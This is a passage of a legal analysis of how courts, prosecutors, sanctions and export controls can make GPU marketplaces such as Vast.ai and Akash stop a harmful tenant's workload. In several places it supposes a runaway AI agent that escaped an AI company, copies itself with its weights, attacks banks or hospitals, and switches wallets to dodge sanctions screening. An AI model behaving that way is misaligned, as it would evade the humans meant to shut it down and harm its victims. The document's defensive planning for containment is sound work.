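Someone who wants a program stopped should first write down whatever identifies it: the host's IP address, what the program did, the exact times with their time zone and, on Akash, the wallet and lease. They should also ask the operator in writing to keep its records. The police can require the operator to do so under the Stored Communications Act, the main federal law on data held by online services. A provider must preserve existing records for 90 days when a government body asks, and for another 90 if it asks again.

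The complaint then has to go to whoever can stop the program. On Dispersed that may be OTOY as well as the Foundation, and on Akash it may be the host.

Asking the operator to act voluntarily is usually the fastest option, and people who skip it can look unreasonable. In 2014 Microsoft obtained an order over 23 web domains belonging to the company No-IP. No-IP complained that it first heard of Microsoft's concerns at 7 a.m. on 30 June, when its chief executive received the order at his home (Krebs on Security, 2014). The company said its abuse department answered requests within 24 hours.

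A company's failed attempt to solve a problem without a court can also strengthen its later request for a court order. Microsoft revoked more than 200 fraudulent software certificates in October 2025, but the criminals behind them carried on. The judge who later granted an injunction treated this as a reason for the court to step in, according to internetcases' *Microsoft secures court order disrupting malware code-signing operation* (2026).

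The main reason not to ask the operator before going to court is that it might warn the tenant. A complainant who fears this can go straight to a judge and ask for secrecy. Otherwise, she could send the operator her complaint at 9 a.m. and ask for an answer by noon, while her lawyer drafts the court application.

If the operator refuses, the complainant needs its records and an urgent court order, and can request both at once. On 11 June, the judge in the Florida case approved the restraining order, early access to evidence, temporary secrecy and electronic service on the defendants.

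She then has to serve the order, or formally deliver it. It should go to the operator's lawyers and to whoever answers urgent abuse complaints, because a document sent to a general inbox on a Friday evening may go unread until Monday.

Finally, she has to check that the operator has stopped the program as well as suspending the account. The operator should state which containers it stopped, when it stopped them, and where the preserved data is. The host can confirm that the containers are gone.

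### Restraining orders and the people they bind

A temporary restraining order is a short-term order that a judge can grant before hearing from the other side. Any person or company with a legal claim can apply. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, as summarised in Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 65*, the applicant needs sworn facts showing that immediate and irreparable injury will happen before the other side can be heard. The applicant's lawyer must also certify in writing what was done to notify the other side, or why notice shouldn't be required.

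Such an order normally lasts up to 14 days. To keep it in force during the lawsuit, the applicant needs a preliminary injunction, which requires notice to the other side. In *Google LLC v. Does 1–25* (2025), the Southern District of New York listed what the applicant must show: irreparable harm, a strong enough case, a balance of hardships in the applicant's favour, and a benefit to the public. Google was acting against BadBox 2.0, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices under one group's control) with more than ten million devices. It had to deposit a $75,000 bond, which would be a serious obstacle for many private victims.

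Stopping a marketplace workload through an injunction is difficult because the tenant is the wrongdoer, but the operator has the stop command. Under Rule 65, as reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, an injunction binds only the parties, their officers, agents, employees and lawyers, and anyone "in active concert or participation" with them, provided they have actual notice of the order. An operator that nobody has sued is bound only if it falls into the last group.

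On 14 May 2015, record companies served Cloudflare, a company that speeds up and protects websites, with a restraining order they had obtained against the unknown people running a copy of the music site Grooveshark. Cloudflare replied that the order didn't apply to it. The next day, an anonymous user opened a free Cloudflare account and connected another Grooveshark address to the service.

In *Arista Records, LLC v. Tkach*, Judge Alison Nathan of the Southern District of New York decided on 3 June 2015 that the order had bound Cloudflare all along. Cloudflare had argued that its service was automatic and that the site would survive without it. Nathan found that neither these points nor Cloudflare's lack of any wish to help the defendants excused it, because it knew of the order and its service was helping them break it.

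An operator such as Vast.ai would be in a similar position if it received an order naming a tenant's account and then let that account start another instance. A job already running when the order arrived is a harder case. Nathan distinguished an earlier decision about a website that had only kept hosting defamatory posts after an injunction against the people who wrote them. Vast.ai does more for a running job, because it keeps charging the tenant and passing her commands to the machine, but a judge might not think this is enough to distinguish the two cases.

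Applicants can't solve the problem by writing "service providers" into the order. In *McGraw Hill LLC v. Doe 1* (Southern District of New York, 2020), publishers asked for that wording, and Judge Lewis Liman struck it although nobody had opposed it. The injunction already covered any providers in active concert with the defendants, and extending it to other providers would have bound them without the court hearing from them.

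In a brief in another copyright case, the digital-rights group EFF (2022) objected more broadly that courts should bind outside service providers only on a robust showing of active concert, and that making providers hunt for unnamed infringing sites would lead them to block lawful ones. This is a good argument against ordering an operator to find every copy of a program, but a much weaker one against ordering it to stop one container whose number the applicant already has.

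An operator that disputes whether the order covers it can therefore delay complying. Cloudflare's objection took 20 days to resolve, and because the objection had a reasonable basis, the judge didn't make Cloudflare pay the record companies' legal fees. An applicant who expects resistance should sue the operator as well, if she has a claim against it, or ask the judge for an order addressed to the operator by name.

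### The All Writs Act

Orders addressed to an outsider usually rest on the All Writs Act, first enacted in 1789. It lets federal courts issue "all writs necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". A court uses the Act to make some other order work, such as a warrant or an injunction, and the Act can't start a case by itself.

The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977). In March 1976 the FBI was investigating illegal gambling and had a court's permission to record the numbers dialled from two telephones. It needed spare lines to install the equipment without alerting the suspects, but the company refused to lease them. The FBI searched the neighbourhood for four days and found no other way to install the equipment undetected.

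The Supreme Court held that the trial court could order the company to help. The gamblers were using the company's facilities, so it wasn't too far removed from the case. The help took little effort, the FBI would pay for it, and the surveillance couldn't have worked without it. The Court also noted that the company regularly used the same recording devices to check bills and detect fraud. But it warned that courts may not impose "unreasonable burdens" on third parties.

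Most of this reasoning also applies to a marketplace with a control server. A dangerous tenant would be using Vast.ai's facilities, and Vast.ai already stops containers whenever a balance reaches zero, so stopping one more would take almost no extra effort. However, New York Telephone was a heavily regulated utility with a duty to serve the public, and no GPU marketplace is. The vote on this part of the case was also only five to four.

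The Google injunction ordered the domain registries to transfer the botnet's domains to Google's control, under the All Writs Act, within three business days or as soon as practicable. For the companies hosting the botnet's servers, it only let Google serve the order "requesting" that they use best efforts to disable the servers, preserve the data and avoid warning the defendants. A GPU marketplace resembles the hosting companies more than the registries, so a lawyer who copied the order's wording would probably get only a request to the operator, and would have to ask the judge separately to require the operator to act.

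### Warrants, records and emergencies

Only the government can get a search warrant. A federal officer or prosecutor must show a judge probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime or property used to commit one. In 1977, the Supreme Court read this power broadly enough to cover electronic information. Officers with a warrant could copy a container's data and stop the program by seizing the host's machine. To make the operator send the stop command instead, prosecutors would probably add a request under the All Writs Act.

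The government can also sue to stop a crime in progress. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*, the Justice Department used two statutes, one on fraud and one on illegal interception, to seek an order against the administrators of Avalanche, a hosting network for criminals. In April 2017, the Justice Department (2017) asked for an order redirecting the Kelihos botnet's traffic to substitute servers. It had to apply separately for an order letting it record where that traffic came from.

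The Stored Communications Act deals only with information. It covers companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public over a network, which seems to include GPU marketplaces, although operators might dispute it. Police with a subpoena can obtain the tenant's name, address, connection times, IP addresses and means of payment. More detailed records generally require a court order based on specific facts, and the contents of stored files require a warrant.

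Since 2018 the Act has also covered data that a provider controls outside the United States. It is debatable whether Vast.ai "controls" the files on a third party's disk in Czechia, but its systems' ability to fetch logs from that machine and delete the container would help a prosecutor argue that it does.

In an emergency, the Act lets a provider give data to the government without legal process if the provider believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious physical injury. An agent interfering with a hospital's equipment might meet that condition, but one emptying bank accounts probably wouldn't. The provider may still refuse, and handing over data doesn't stop the agent.

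A private victim can't use the Act to demand anything. Under the Act, a provider may give her account records voluntarily, but not the contents of communications. If the provider refuses, she can sue unnamed defendants and ask the judge for early subpoenas, as Microsoft did in Florida.

| Instrument | Who may apply | What they must show | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | Anyone with a legal claim | Immediate, irreparable injury | Stop helping the tenant, if the order binds it |
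| Preliminary injunction | Anyone with a legal claim | Irreparable harm, a good case, fairness and public benefit | The same, for longer |
| All Writs Act order | A party to a case, or the government | That another order needs the operator's help, at a reasonable burden | Whatever the order specifies |
| Search warrant | The government | Probable cause | Allow the search and seizure |
| Subpoena or order under the Stored Communications Act | The government | Relevance for a subpoena, specific facts for an order | Hand over records |
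| Emergency disclosure | The government or a victim's representative may ask, but only the government may receive contents | The provider's good-faith belief in danger to life or limb | Nothing, since disclosure is voluntary |
| Early subpoena in a lawsuit | Anyone who has sued | Good cause | Hand over account records |

### Trickbot, October 2020

The best-documented example of a court order covering many hosting companies at once comes from Microsoft's legal action against Trickbot, a botnet that delivered ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay). Microsoft wanted to disrupt the botnet before the American election on 3 November 2020.

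A federal court in Virginia granted the order on 6 October. Microsoft had argued that the criminals were abusing its trademark (Fortune, 2020). The trademark claim gave a private company standing to sue, though it had little to do with ransomware. A bank or hospital attacked by an AI agent would need its own grounds to sue.

According to Microsoft's announcement, quoted in Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Command and Microsoft Are Both Disrupting TrickBot* (2020), the court order let Microsoft and its partners disable the servers' IP addresses, make their contents inaccessible, suspend all services to the botnet's operators, and block any attempt to buy or lease more servers. The equivalent steps in a GPU marketplace would be stopping the containers, closing the account and refusing new leases.

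Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) gives the results up to 18 October. The company first identified 69 servers and disabled 62. The other seven were hijacked household and office devices, which take longer to clean because they belong to innocent people. The criminals then tried to add 59 new servers, and Microsoft and its partners disabled all but one. Microsoft went back to court for orders covering the replacements.

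Some of the replacements lasted less than three hours after Microsoft identified them, including the time spent finding the hosting company and deciding on the legal method. One hosting company disabled a server less than six minutes after Microsoft notified it.

These figures are a rare measurement of how quickly new copies appear and are taken down. If the 59 new servers all appeared in the 12 days after the first order, the criminals were adding about five a day. If each one survived for three hours, an average of fewer than one would have been running at a time. The real number was probably higher, because the three hours don't include the time before Microsoft noticed a server, and Microsoft reported that speed for only some of them.

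Outside experts were more doubtful at the start. Paul Vixie of the security company Farsight told the Associated Press that the approach wouldn't scale because too many servers sat behind "uncooperative national borders". Another company, Intel 471, saw no significant effect on 12 October, Fortune reported. Microsoft's count came six days later and addresses the narrower question of whether hosting companies would cooperate. But Microsoft was describing its own success, and it also saw the criminals trying to spread their software through a rival group's network.

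The result also applies less well to AI agents than to botnets. Trickbot's infected computers depended on a few central servers for their instructions. An agent that has copied itself, including its weights, does not need central servers. If it had 128 copies, removing 120 would leave eight that could each start again.

### A host in Dubai

A more recent case is closer to a GPU marketplace because it involved many rented machines. Fox Tempest, a criminal service that disguised malware as trustworthy software, had been running since May 2025, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026). It had created more than 580 fraudulent Microsoft accounts, using forged government identity documents and shell companies to get past the identity checks.

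Microsoft sued four unnamed defendants in New York on 5 May 2026 and obtained a court order three days later. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Takes Down Fox Tempest for Providing Ransomware-Enabling Signing Tool* reported that Microsoft then worked with Cloudzy, a legitimate hosting company in Dubai, to disable hundreds of virtual machines hosted there. On 22 May the court granted a preliminary injunction directing Cloudzy and the domain seller GoDaddy to keep the defendants' web domain out of their control.

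An American court would have had trouble enforcing its order against Cloudzy, a company in Dubai. But the order gave Cloudzy a judge's finding that the affected customers were probably criminals, which it could cite if they complained about losing their machines. A market operator reluctant to refuse a workload might want a similar order.

The case also shows why searching court records is a poor way to find out whether a judge has ever ordered a marketplace to remove a tenant. It stayed secret for two weeks, until Microsoft had acted. Its title names only Microsoft and the unknown defendants, so a search for cases against Cloudzy would miss it. An order served on Vast.ai or Overclock Labs could be just as hard to find.

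### Reaching the Render Network Foundation

Vast.ai and Overclock Labs are American corporations, so an American court can order them to act and punish them if they don't. The Render Network Foundation is in the Cayman Islands.

An American court may still have power over the Foundation. Courts look at a foreign defendant's dealings with the place where the case is brought, and until May 2026 the Foundation accepted Dispersed hosts only from the United States and Canada. A victim in California whose attacker was running on a Dispersed machine in California would have a reasonable argument, but the Foundation could dispute it, which might take weeks.

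It may be quicker to seek an order against the people who run the servers. If the Foundation is a party to the case, Rule 65 also binds its officers, agents and employees once they know about the order. If engineers at OTOY in Los Angeles can log in to the server that assigns jobs, an order against OTOY would cover their access, and the court would not need jurisdiction over the Foundation. If they can't log in, OTOY's closeness to the Foundation would help little. Litigants should therefore use the first subpoena to OTOY to find out who administers that server.

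The record companies in the Grooveshark case made a similar choice. They served their order on two companies that had registered web addresses for the site, and both complied. The site then moved to an address registered through a Swiss company. Around then, the record companies turned to Cloudflare, an American company whose services all the addresses used.

Applicants can also go to the foreign court. Microsoft did this in January 2026 against RedVDS, a service that rented virtual desktops to fraudsters. Microsoft obtained one order in Florida and, because a British company was hosting the machines, another in Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft DCU uses UK courts to hunt down cyber criminals*.

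The Cayman equivalent would be an application to the Grand Court. Like English courts, it can make a Norwich Pharmacal order, which requires someone mixed up in wrongdoing, even innocently, to disclose who is responsible. A victim could use one to get a tenant's identity from the Foundation. The Grand Court can also grant a temporary injunction in support of a lawsuit in another country. The applicant would need Cayman lawyers and would usually have to promise to pay for any damage the order caused if it turned out to be wrong. The Grand Court is unlikely to simply enforce a temporary American order.

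Prosecutors can also use a mutual legal assistance treaty that covers the Cayman Islands, under which one government asks another to collect evidence. Private victims can't use it. Requests commonly take months, so the treaty can help with a prosecution but is almost no use when a program has to be stopped within hours.

### When nobody knows who the defendant is

American courts are used to cases against unidentified defendants, whom they call John Does. The judge in the BadBox case found that the court had jurisdiction over 25 unidentified people because they had infected devices in New York, and allowed Google to notify them by email and on a website. In *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2*, which concerned the Necurs botnet, the defendants never appeared, and Microsoft won a permanent injunction by default.

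If a runaway AI agent has no person behind it, a lawsuit may have no real defendant. A program can't be a defendant, and a judge can't fine it or send it to prison for contempt. The operator's position is also less clear, because Rule 65 covers people who act in concert with a party, and without a real defendant there may be nobody for the operator to act in concert with.

The claim itself could also fail. According to the BadBox order, the federal computer crime law prohibits *knowingly* sending harmful code and *intentionally* causing damage. If an agent attacked a bank and no human wanted or expected it to, the bank's lawyers might struggle to show who had the necessary intent.

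When the case is filed, however, hardly anyone will be able to prove that an agent has no human behind it. Somebody started it, and somebody may be paying for it or receiving what it earns. A lawyer can sue "the persons who launched, fund or control" the program in good faith if the evidence supports that, and can request the operator's payment records to find them. If the agent escaped from an AI company, the company itself may be willing to ask the court for the shutdown.

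Prosecutors have an advantage here because a warrant is directed at property, so they don't need to name anyone. They must still show probable cause of a crime, so intent is still a problem, but a judge would probably be satisfied if a human attacker was the most likely explanation.

If all of this fails, an operator whose terms let it end any job, as Dispersed's do, can still stop the workload without a judge deciding who the tenant is.

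### Saying exactly what to stop

Rule 65 requires an injunction to describe "in reasonable detail" what people must do or stop doing, without referring them to another document. An order to "stop the rogue AI agent" would fail this test because the employee who received it wouldn't know which of thousands of containers to stop.

In the Grooveshark case, Cloudflare objected that it could recognise the defendants' accounts only by the word "grooveshark" in their web addresses. The judge replied, in effect, that this was enough, because the order covered exactly those addresses. A GPU workload rarely has such a distinctive label. The tenant can rename the container, and changing a single byte of the program changes its digital fingerprint.

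An IP address can also be misleading, because several tenants on one eight-GPU machine may share it. If eight tenants were each renting one GPU and an order required the host to disconnect "the machine at this address", seven innocent people would lose their work. The applicant should also give the time of the attack, the network port and anything else that distinguishes one container from another.

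The best identifiers for a court order are the ones the operator uses in its own commands. On Vast.ai these are the instance number and the account, and on Akash they are the wallet address and the deployment number. A victim usually doesn't know these identifiers, so she may first need to use the IP address to get the account from the operator, then ask the judge for an order that names it. The judge could also issue a single order requiring the operator to find which account was using a given machine at a given date and time, stop that account's containers and report their numbers to the court.

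An order this precise will soon be out of date if the tenant comes back. The BadBox order let Google return to the judge and add new domains. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* describes cases that went further, with a "court monitor" overseeing the order so that the company could take down new infrastructure quickly. In one case, against a Chinese espionage group, the monitor served from the 2021 action until June 2025.

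A monitor would suit a case where an agent keeps opening new accounts. The judge would have to specify in advance what evidence links a new account to the old tenant, such as the same payment card or model weights. Otherwise, the monitor would decide whose programs to stop, and innocent tenants could lose theirs because they used the same public software.

### What an operator can't do

In American law, inability to obey an order is a defence to civil contempt, but the person claiming it must produce evidence. Overclock Labs could say that it has no key for a self-custodial tenant's lease. If that is true, it could not obey an order to close the lease.

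A judge could perhaps order the company to write new software, but the limit on unreasonable burdens makes this much harder. The Lowell Milken Institute's *All Writs Act Handout* (2016) pairs the telephone decision with a Brooklyn case in which Magistrate Judge James Orenstein refused to order Apple to help prosecutors get into a locked iPhone. He thought that the All Writs Act didn't give him the power, and that even if it did, the burden on Apple counted against using it. His decision doesn't bind other courts, but an operator would still cite it if asked to build a stop command that it didn't have.

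A company that can't fully comply with a court order must still do what it can. Overclock could block the tenant's access to its website, hand over its records and identify the hosts running her containers. It couldn't refuse on the grounds that she would find another way in, since Cloudflare made that argument and lost. A company that claims to be powerless should have to say so under oath, because an engineer who has to swear that nobody at the company can log in to hosts' machines will check first.

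The applicant would have to get the program itself from the host. This is simple if the host is a data-centre firm in Texas, but much harder if there are several hosts in different countries, because the applicant needs a separate order from a local court for each one.

An order to a host also needs careful wording. If an Akash lease has a 30-day notice period, a host ordered to "terminate the lease immediately" can't comply until the following month. He could comply within a few minutes with an order to stop the container, disconnect it from the network and keep a copy of its disk.

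## Sanctions and export controls as grounds for refusal

An American market operator must stop serving a tenant whom the US government has sanctioned, even without a court order or a complaint. Sanctions are therefore a quick legal ground for removing a tenant, provided the government already knows who the tenant is. Export controls, which limit who may obtain advanced American chips, have also covered some rented computing power since November 2026. They are aimed at very large customers with ties to countries such as China.

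### What a designation requires

The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs most American sanctions. When OFAC designates a person or company, it adds them to a public list. Anyone subject to American law must then stop providing them with goods or services, block their property (hold it and let nobody use it), and report the blocked property to OFAC within ten business days. The same duties apply to any company at least half owned by designated people, even if OFAC has never listed it.

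Renting out a GPU is a service, so Vast.ai would break the law by leaving a container running for a tenant designated under sanctions, even if it refused the tenant's next payment.

Some sanctions cover whole countries or regions, including Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Crimea. An American company can't serve most customers there, even those OFAC has never sanctioned by name.

Civil liability doesn't depend on fault, so a company can owe a penalty even if it didn't know who its customer was. In 2025 the maximum was about $378,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. OFAC usually asks for much less, especially from companies that screened their customers carefully or reported the violation themselves. Criminal punishment requires a wilful violation.

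Since 2018 OFAC has also listed cryptocurrency addresses belonging to designated people. It warns that these lists are probably incomplete, so an operator that learns of another wallet belonging to the same person must block it too.

### From OFAC's list to a tenant's account

Suppose OFAC adds a man to its sanctions list and publishes his name, two aliases, date of birth, email address and Bitcoin address. A marketplace's software or a hired screening company downloads the new entry and compares it with the marketplace's accounts and payments. An employee then checks any matches, because many people share a name. If the match is real, the operator locks the account, stops the containers, blocks the remaining balance and reports it.

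The operator can't stop his job by refunding his unspent credits, because that would hand blocked property to a sanctioned person.

Akash's escrow complicates this because closing a lease returns the unspent deposit to the tenant's wallet. If the tenant pays by card, Console controls that wallet, so Overclock Labs could close the lease and hold the money there. If the tenant controls the wallet, a host who closes the lease can't intercept the refund. But if the host leaves the lease open, the escrow keeps paying him with a sanctioned person's money. An American host in this position should probably stop the container at once and ask OFAC what to do about the lease.

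Payment companies have the same duties, and OFAC has penalised one that Vast.ai uses. In February 2021 BitPay agreed to pay $507,375 to settle claims about purchases made through its service between 2013 and 2018. BitPay screened its direct customers, the merchants, but didn't properly screen their buyers, even though it had information about where the buyers were, including IP addresses for some of them. OFAC counted 2,102 transactions with people in places such as Crimea, Cuba, Iran and North Korea, worth about $129,000 in total, or about $61 each.

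After the BitPay settlement, OFAC will expect any marketplace that logs its tenants' IP addresses, as Vast.ai does, to use those addresses in its screening. A marketplace such as Dispersed, whose tenants may arrive through another company, would repeat BitPay's mistake if it screened only its direct customers.

### The hosting companies that OFAC sanctioned in 2025

OFAC designated several companies in 2025 for supplying criminals with servers or internet addresses.

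| Date in 2025 | Company | Based in | What OFAC accused it of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February | Zservers | Russia | Leasing servers to users of the LockBit ransomware |
| 29 May | Funnull | Philippines | Supplying infrastructure for investment-scam websites |
| 1 July | Aeza Group | Russia | Hosting ransomware groups, password-stealing programs and an online drug market |
| 19 November | Media Land | Russia | Hosting ransomware groups, including LockBit |

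Funnull is the closest example of a problem that GPU marketplaces might have. It bought IP addresses in bulk from large cloud companies and resold them to the scammers, so the cloud companies saw one corporate customer instead of many criminals. OFAC linked Funnull to more than $200 million in losses reported by American victims. After OFAC designated Funnull, American cloud companies had to cut off its whole account, so they didn't need to work out which of its customers were dangerous.

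OFAC accused Zservers, Aeza and Media Land of selling "bulletproof" hosting, which criminals choose because the company ignores or obstructs complaints about them. A marketplace that has a bad tenant but answers abuse complaints has little reason to fear a similar designation. One that repeatedly ignored complaints while taking the tenants' money would start to resemble those companies.

A designated company can also come back under a new name. OFAC said Aeza had used Hypercore, a British company, to move its IP addresses out of reach of the July sanctions. OFAC designated Hypercore 141 days after those sanctions, on the same day as Media Land. An AI agent could change its identity far more often than Aeza did, because making a new wallet takes less effort than registering a company.

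### The Tornado Cash cases

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that pools people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't easily tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit. It runs on smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. In August 2022 OFAC sanctioned it and listed the contracts' addresses, because North Korean hackers and other criminals had used it to launder money. By then nobody could alter or switch off the main contracts, because the developers had permanently given up that ability in 2020.

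Six users sued the Treasury, and in November 2024 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The law behind the sanctions, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, lets the government block a foreign person's property. The judges reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can keep others from using it. Nobody could keep anyone from using Tornado Cash's immutable smart contracts, so they weren't property and OFAC couldn't block them. The court also rejected the Treasury's argument that they were contracts or services in the legal sense, and left any change in the law to Congress.

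The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list in March 2025. It has since softened its view of mixers in general. In 2026 it told Congress that they can serve legitimate financial privacy purposes, according to Asianet Newsable's *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet*.

Removing the sanctions didn't end the prosecution of Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's founders. In August 2025 a Manhattan jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* (2026) reports that the sanctions charge is based on prosecutors' claim that Storm kept operating Tornado Cash after OFAC listed it. Prosecutors asked for an October 2026 retrial on both undecided charges.

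Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to acquit him on every charge. At a hearing in April 2026, his lawyers argued that maintaining a lawful service doesn't make him responsible for the criminals who also use it. Prosecutors replied that he had helped the money launderers and profited from them. Failla didn't decide that day, according to Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*. Anyone relying on the case should check the court's docket for her decision and the result of any retrial.

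### What the cases mean for a marketplace

*Van Loon* is almost no help to a company that runs a control server. Vast.ai owns or rents its servers, can shut people out of them and provides a service by any ordinary definition, so if OFAC lists a tenant, the company can't argue that nobody is in charge.

Akash's blockchain is harder to classify. AKT holders can vote to change its software, so it isn't immutable like Tornado Cash's main contracts, and the Fifth Circuit didn't decide how to treat software that someone can change. The planned move to Solana could change the classification, because the new marketplace program will resemble Tornado Cash more closely if nobody holds its upgrade key, but only slightly if Overclock does.

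The Akash blockchain is not on OFAC's list. The more likely problem is a sanctioned tenant who uses it. In that case, it matters much less whether the blockchain that recorded the lease is anyone's property, because a GPU in Texas is certainly property that a person can rent out, and the host would be providing a service to the tenant either way. A host who saw only a wallet address that wasn't on the list could still be liable in theory. But OFAC has much better targets than a hobbyist who was deceived, and it considers such circumstances when it decides on a penalty.

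Overclock Labs' sanctions exposure varies by activity. Console signs leases and handles money for customers who pay by card, which is plainly a service. The company also runs websites that may help self-custodial tenants place orders, and OFAC could argue that these are services too. Publishing open-source code that a stranger later uses is the weakest basis for liability.

Individual developers can conclude little from the Storm case so far. The jury could not agree on the sanctions charge, so the outcome set no rule. The charge also concerned what Storm allegedly continued to do after the designation, so it has little bearing on a programmer who writes code and then leaves. A developer who learns that a listed person is using a server she runs should stop serving that person, whatever the courts eventually decide about her code.

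*Van Loon* binds only the federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, while Vast.ai, OTOY and Overclock are in California and the government is prosecuting Storm in New York.

### Duties in the Cayman Islands, Britain and the EU

The Cayman Islands are a British overseas territory, and the British government extends its sanctions to them. The Render Network Foundation and the Decentralized Cloud Foundation, which pays for some of Akash's work, must therefore freeze the funds of anyone on the British list and must not make funds or "economic resources" available to them. Britain joined the United States in designating Zservers and Media Land, so these duties apply directly to the foundations' dealings with both.

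British law defines economic resources as assets that a person could use to obtain money, goods or services. Time on a rented GPU probably qualifies, because a tenant can use it to mine cryptocurrency or do paid work. The definition is less direct than the American ban on services, so a careful foundation would ask a Cayman lawyer before relying on it.

American sanctions can still affect the Render Network Foundation in practice. An American director or contractor must obey them wherever the Foundation is registered, and an American host must not run a designated tenant's job. If the Foundation sends such a job to an American host, it may have caused the host to break the law, which is itself a violation.

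EU sanctions apply to people and companies in the EU, and to business that others do there. A host in Czechia would have to comply with them when a tenant rents his machine through Vast.ai, although he usually doesn't know who the tenant is.

### An AI agent has no name to put on the list

OFAC designates people, companies and other organizations, and it lists identifying details such as wallet addresses. It would have very little to list for an AI agent that nobody has identified. The emergency powers law also requires a foreign interest in the property, and since June 2025 the main sanctions programme on cyberattacks has covered only foreign persons. That programme is poorly suited to cases where an American started the agent by mistake or nobody can tell who started it.

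Sanctions can apply to the agent through its links to a person or group, a wallet, or a place. If a designated North Korean group launched the agent and still controls it, a marketplace that knows this must refuse the agent just as it would refuse the group. If the agent pays from a listed wallet, screening software can catch it even if nobody knows it is an agent. If its requests come from a machine in Iran, that location gives the operator grounds to refuse them.

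A complainant can check these possibilities quickly, because OFAC's list is free to search and the tenant's wallet address is public on Akash. She can search the list for that address and for the wallets that sent it money, then give the operator any matches with links to the transactions. A payment from a listed wallet is a good reason for the operator to investigate immediately, though it doesn't prove that the tenant is a listed person, because people can receive cryptocurrency from strangers.

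An agent can easily avoid matching a sanctioned wallet or location by changing wallets and sending its requests through a machine in a country that isn't under sanctions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had no funds, so OFAC would have had no wallet to list.

OFAC can designate a target without a judge's approval, but it normally spends months gathering evidence first. A marketplace that waited for an agent's wallet to appear on the sanctions list would almost certainly be too late.

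### Export controls on rented chips

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of advanced chips. For years it didn't treat renting out a chip in a data centre as exporting it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's earlier advice that export controls didn't cover such a service because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it couldn't lawfully buy.

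Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes guidance that BIS issued in May 2025. Under it, supplying advanced chips to a cloud company that trains AI models for Chinese companies became a "red flag", a warning sign that the supplier must look into. BIS was concerned that the models could be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained a model suited to those uses could be added to BIS's Entity List, which restricts what others may export to it.

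BIS went much further in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. An overseas data centre that already has the chips needs a licence if it starts serving such companies on that scale. One that was already doing so has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt.

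BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly the number of trillions of calculations it can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 can do about 990 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 H100s would reach the threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar figure of 750 from TechCrunch.

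This threshold is far above what most marketplace tenants use. If each copy of an AI agent needed eight H100s, about 95 copies would reach the threshold, and the rule would matter only if they were working for a company in one of the restricted countries. This part of the rule does not cover small rentals to Chinese tenants.

A marketplace might cross the threshold by combining machines. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the total also counts chips in "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose io.net assembled a cluster for one Chinese company from eight data centres in Malaysia with 100 H100s each. No single host would be near the limit, but the cluster would have 800 chips. Whether the hosts count as linked would depend on how closely their machines worked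 together. Hosts that merely list machines on the same website probably wouldn't count as linked.

The rule also puts pressure on hosts who can't identify their tenants. If a data centre won't give a chip supplier information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that operators may need to find out about their customers' customers, because the rule covers services sold through intermediaries. A data centre in Singapore that rents to self-custodial tenants on Akash may know only their wallet addresses. Its supplier could reasonably refuse to sell it more chips until it keeps better records.

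Nvidia has also started to apply pressure. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* repeats a CNBC report that the company won't sell to customers who rent more than half their GPUs to Chinese companies. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that Nvidia will also require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that tracks its chips' location. Location tracking can show that a host has moved a chip, but not who is renting it.

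Official enforcement can be slow, and a supplier may refuse a customer long before any penalty. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 and requested records from Nvidia in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. American agencies were still investigating in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

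### Does BIS have the power to regulate rentals?

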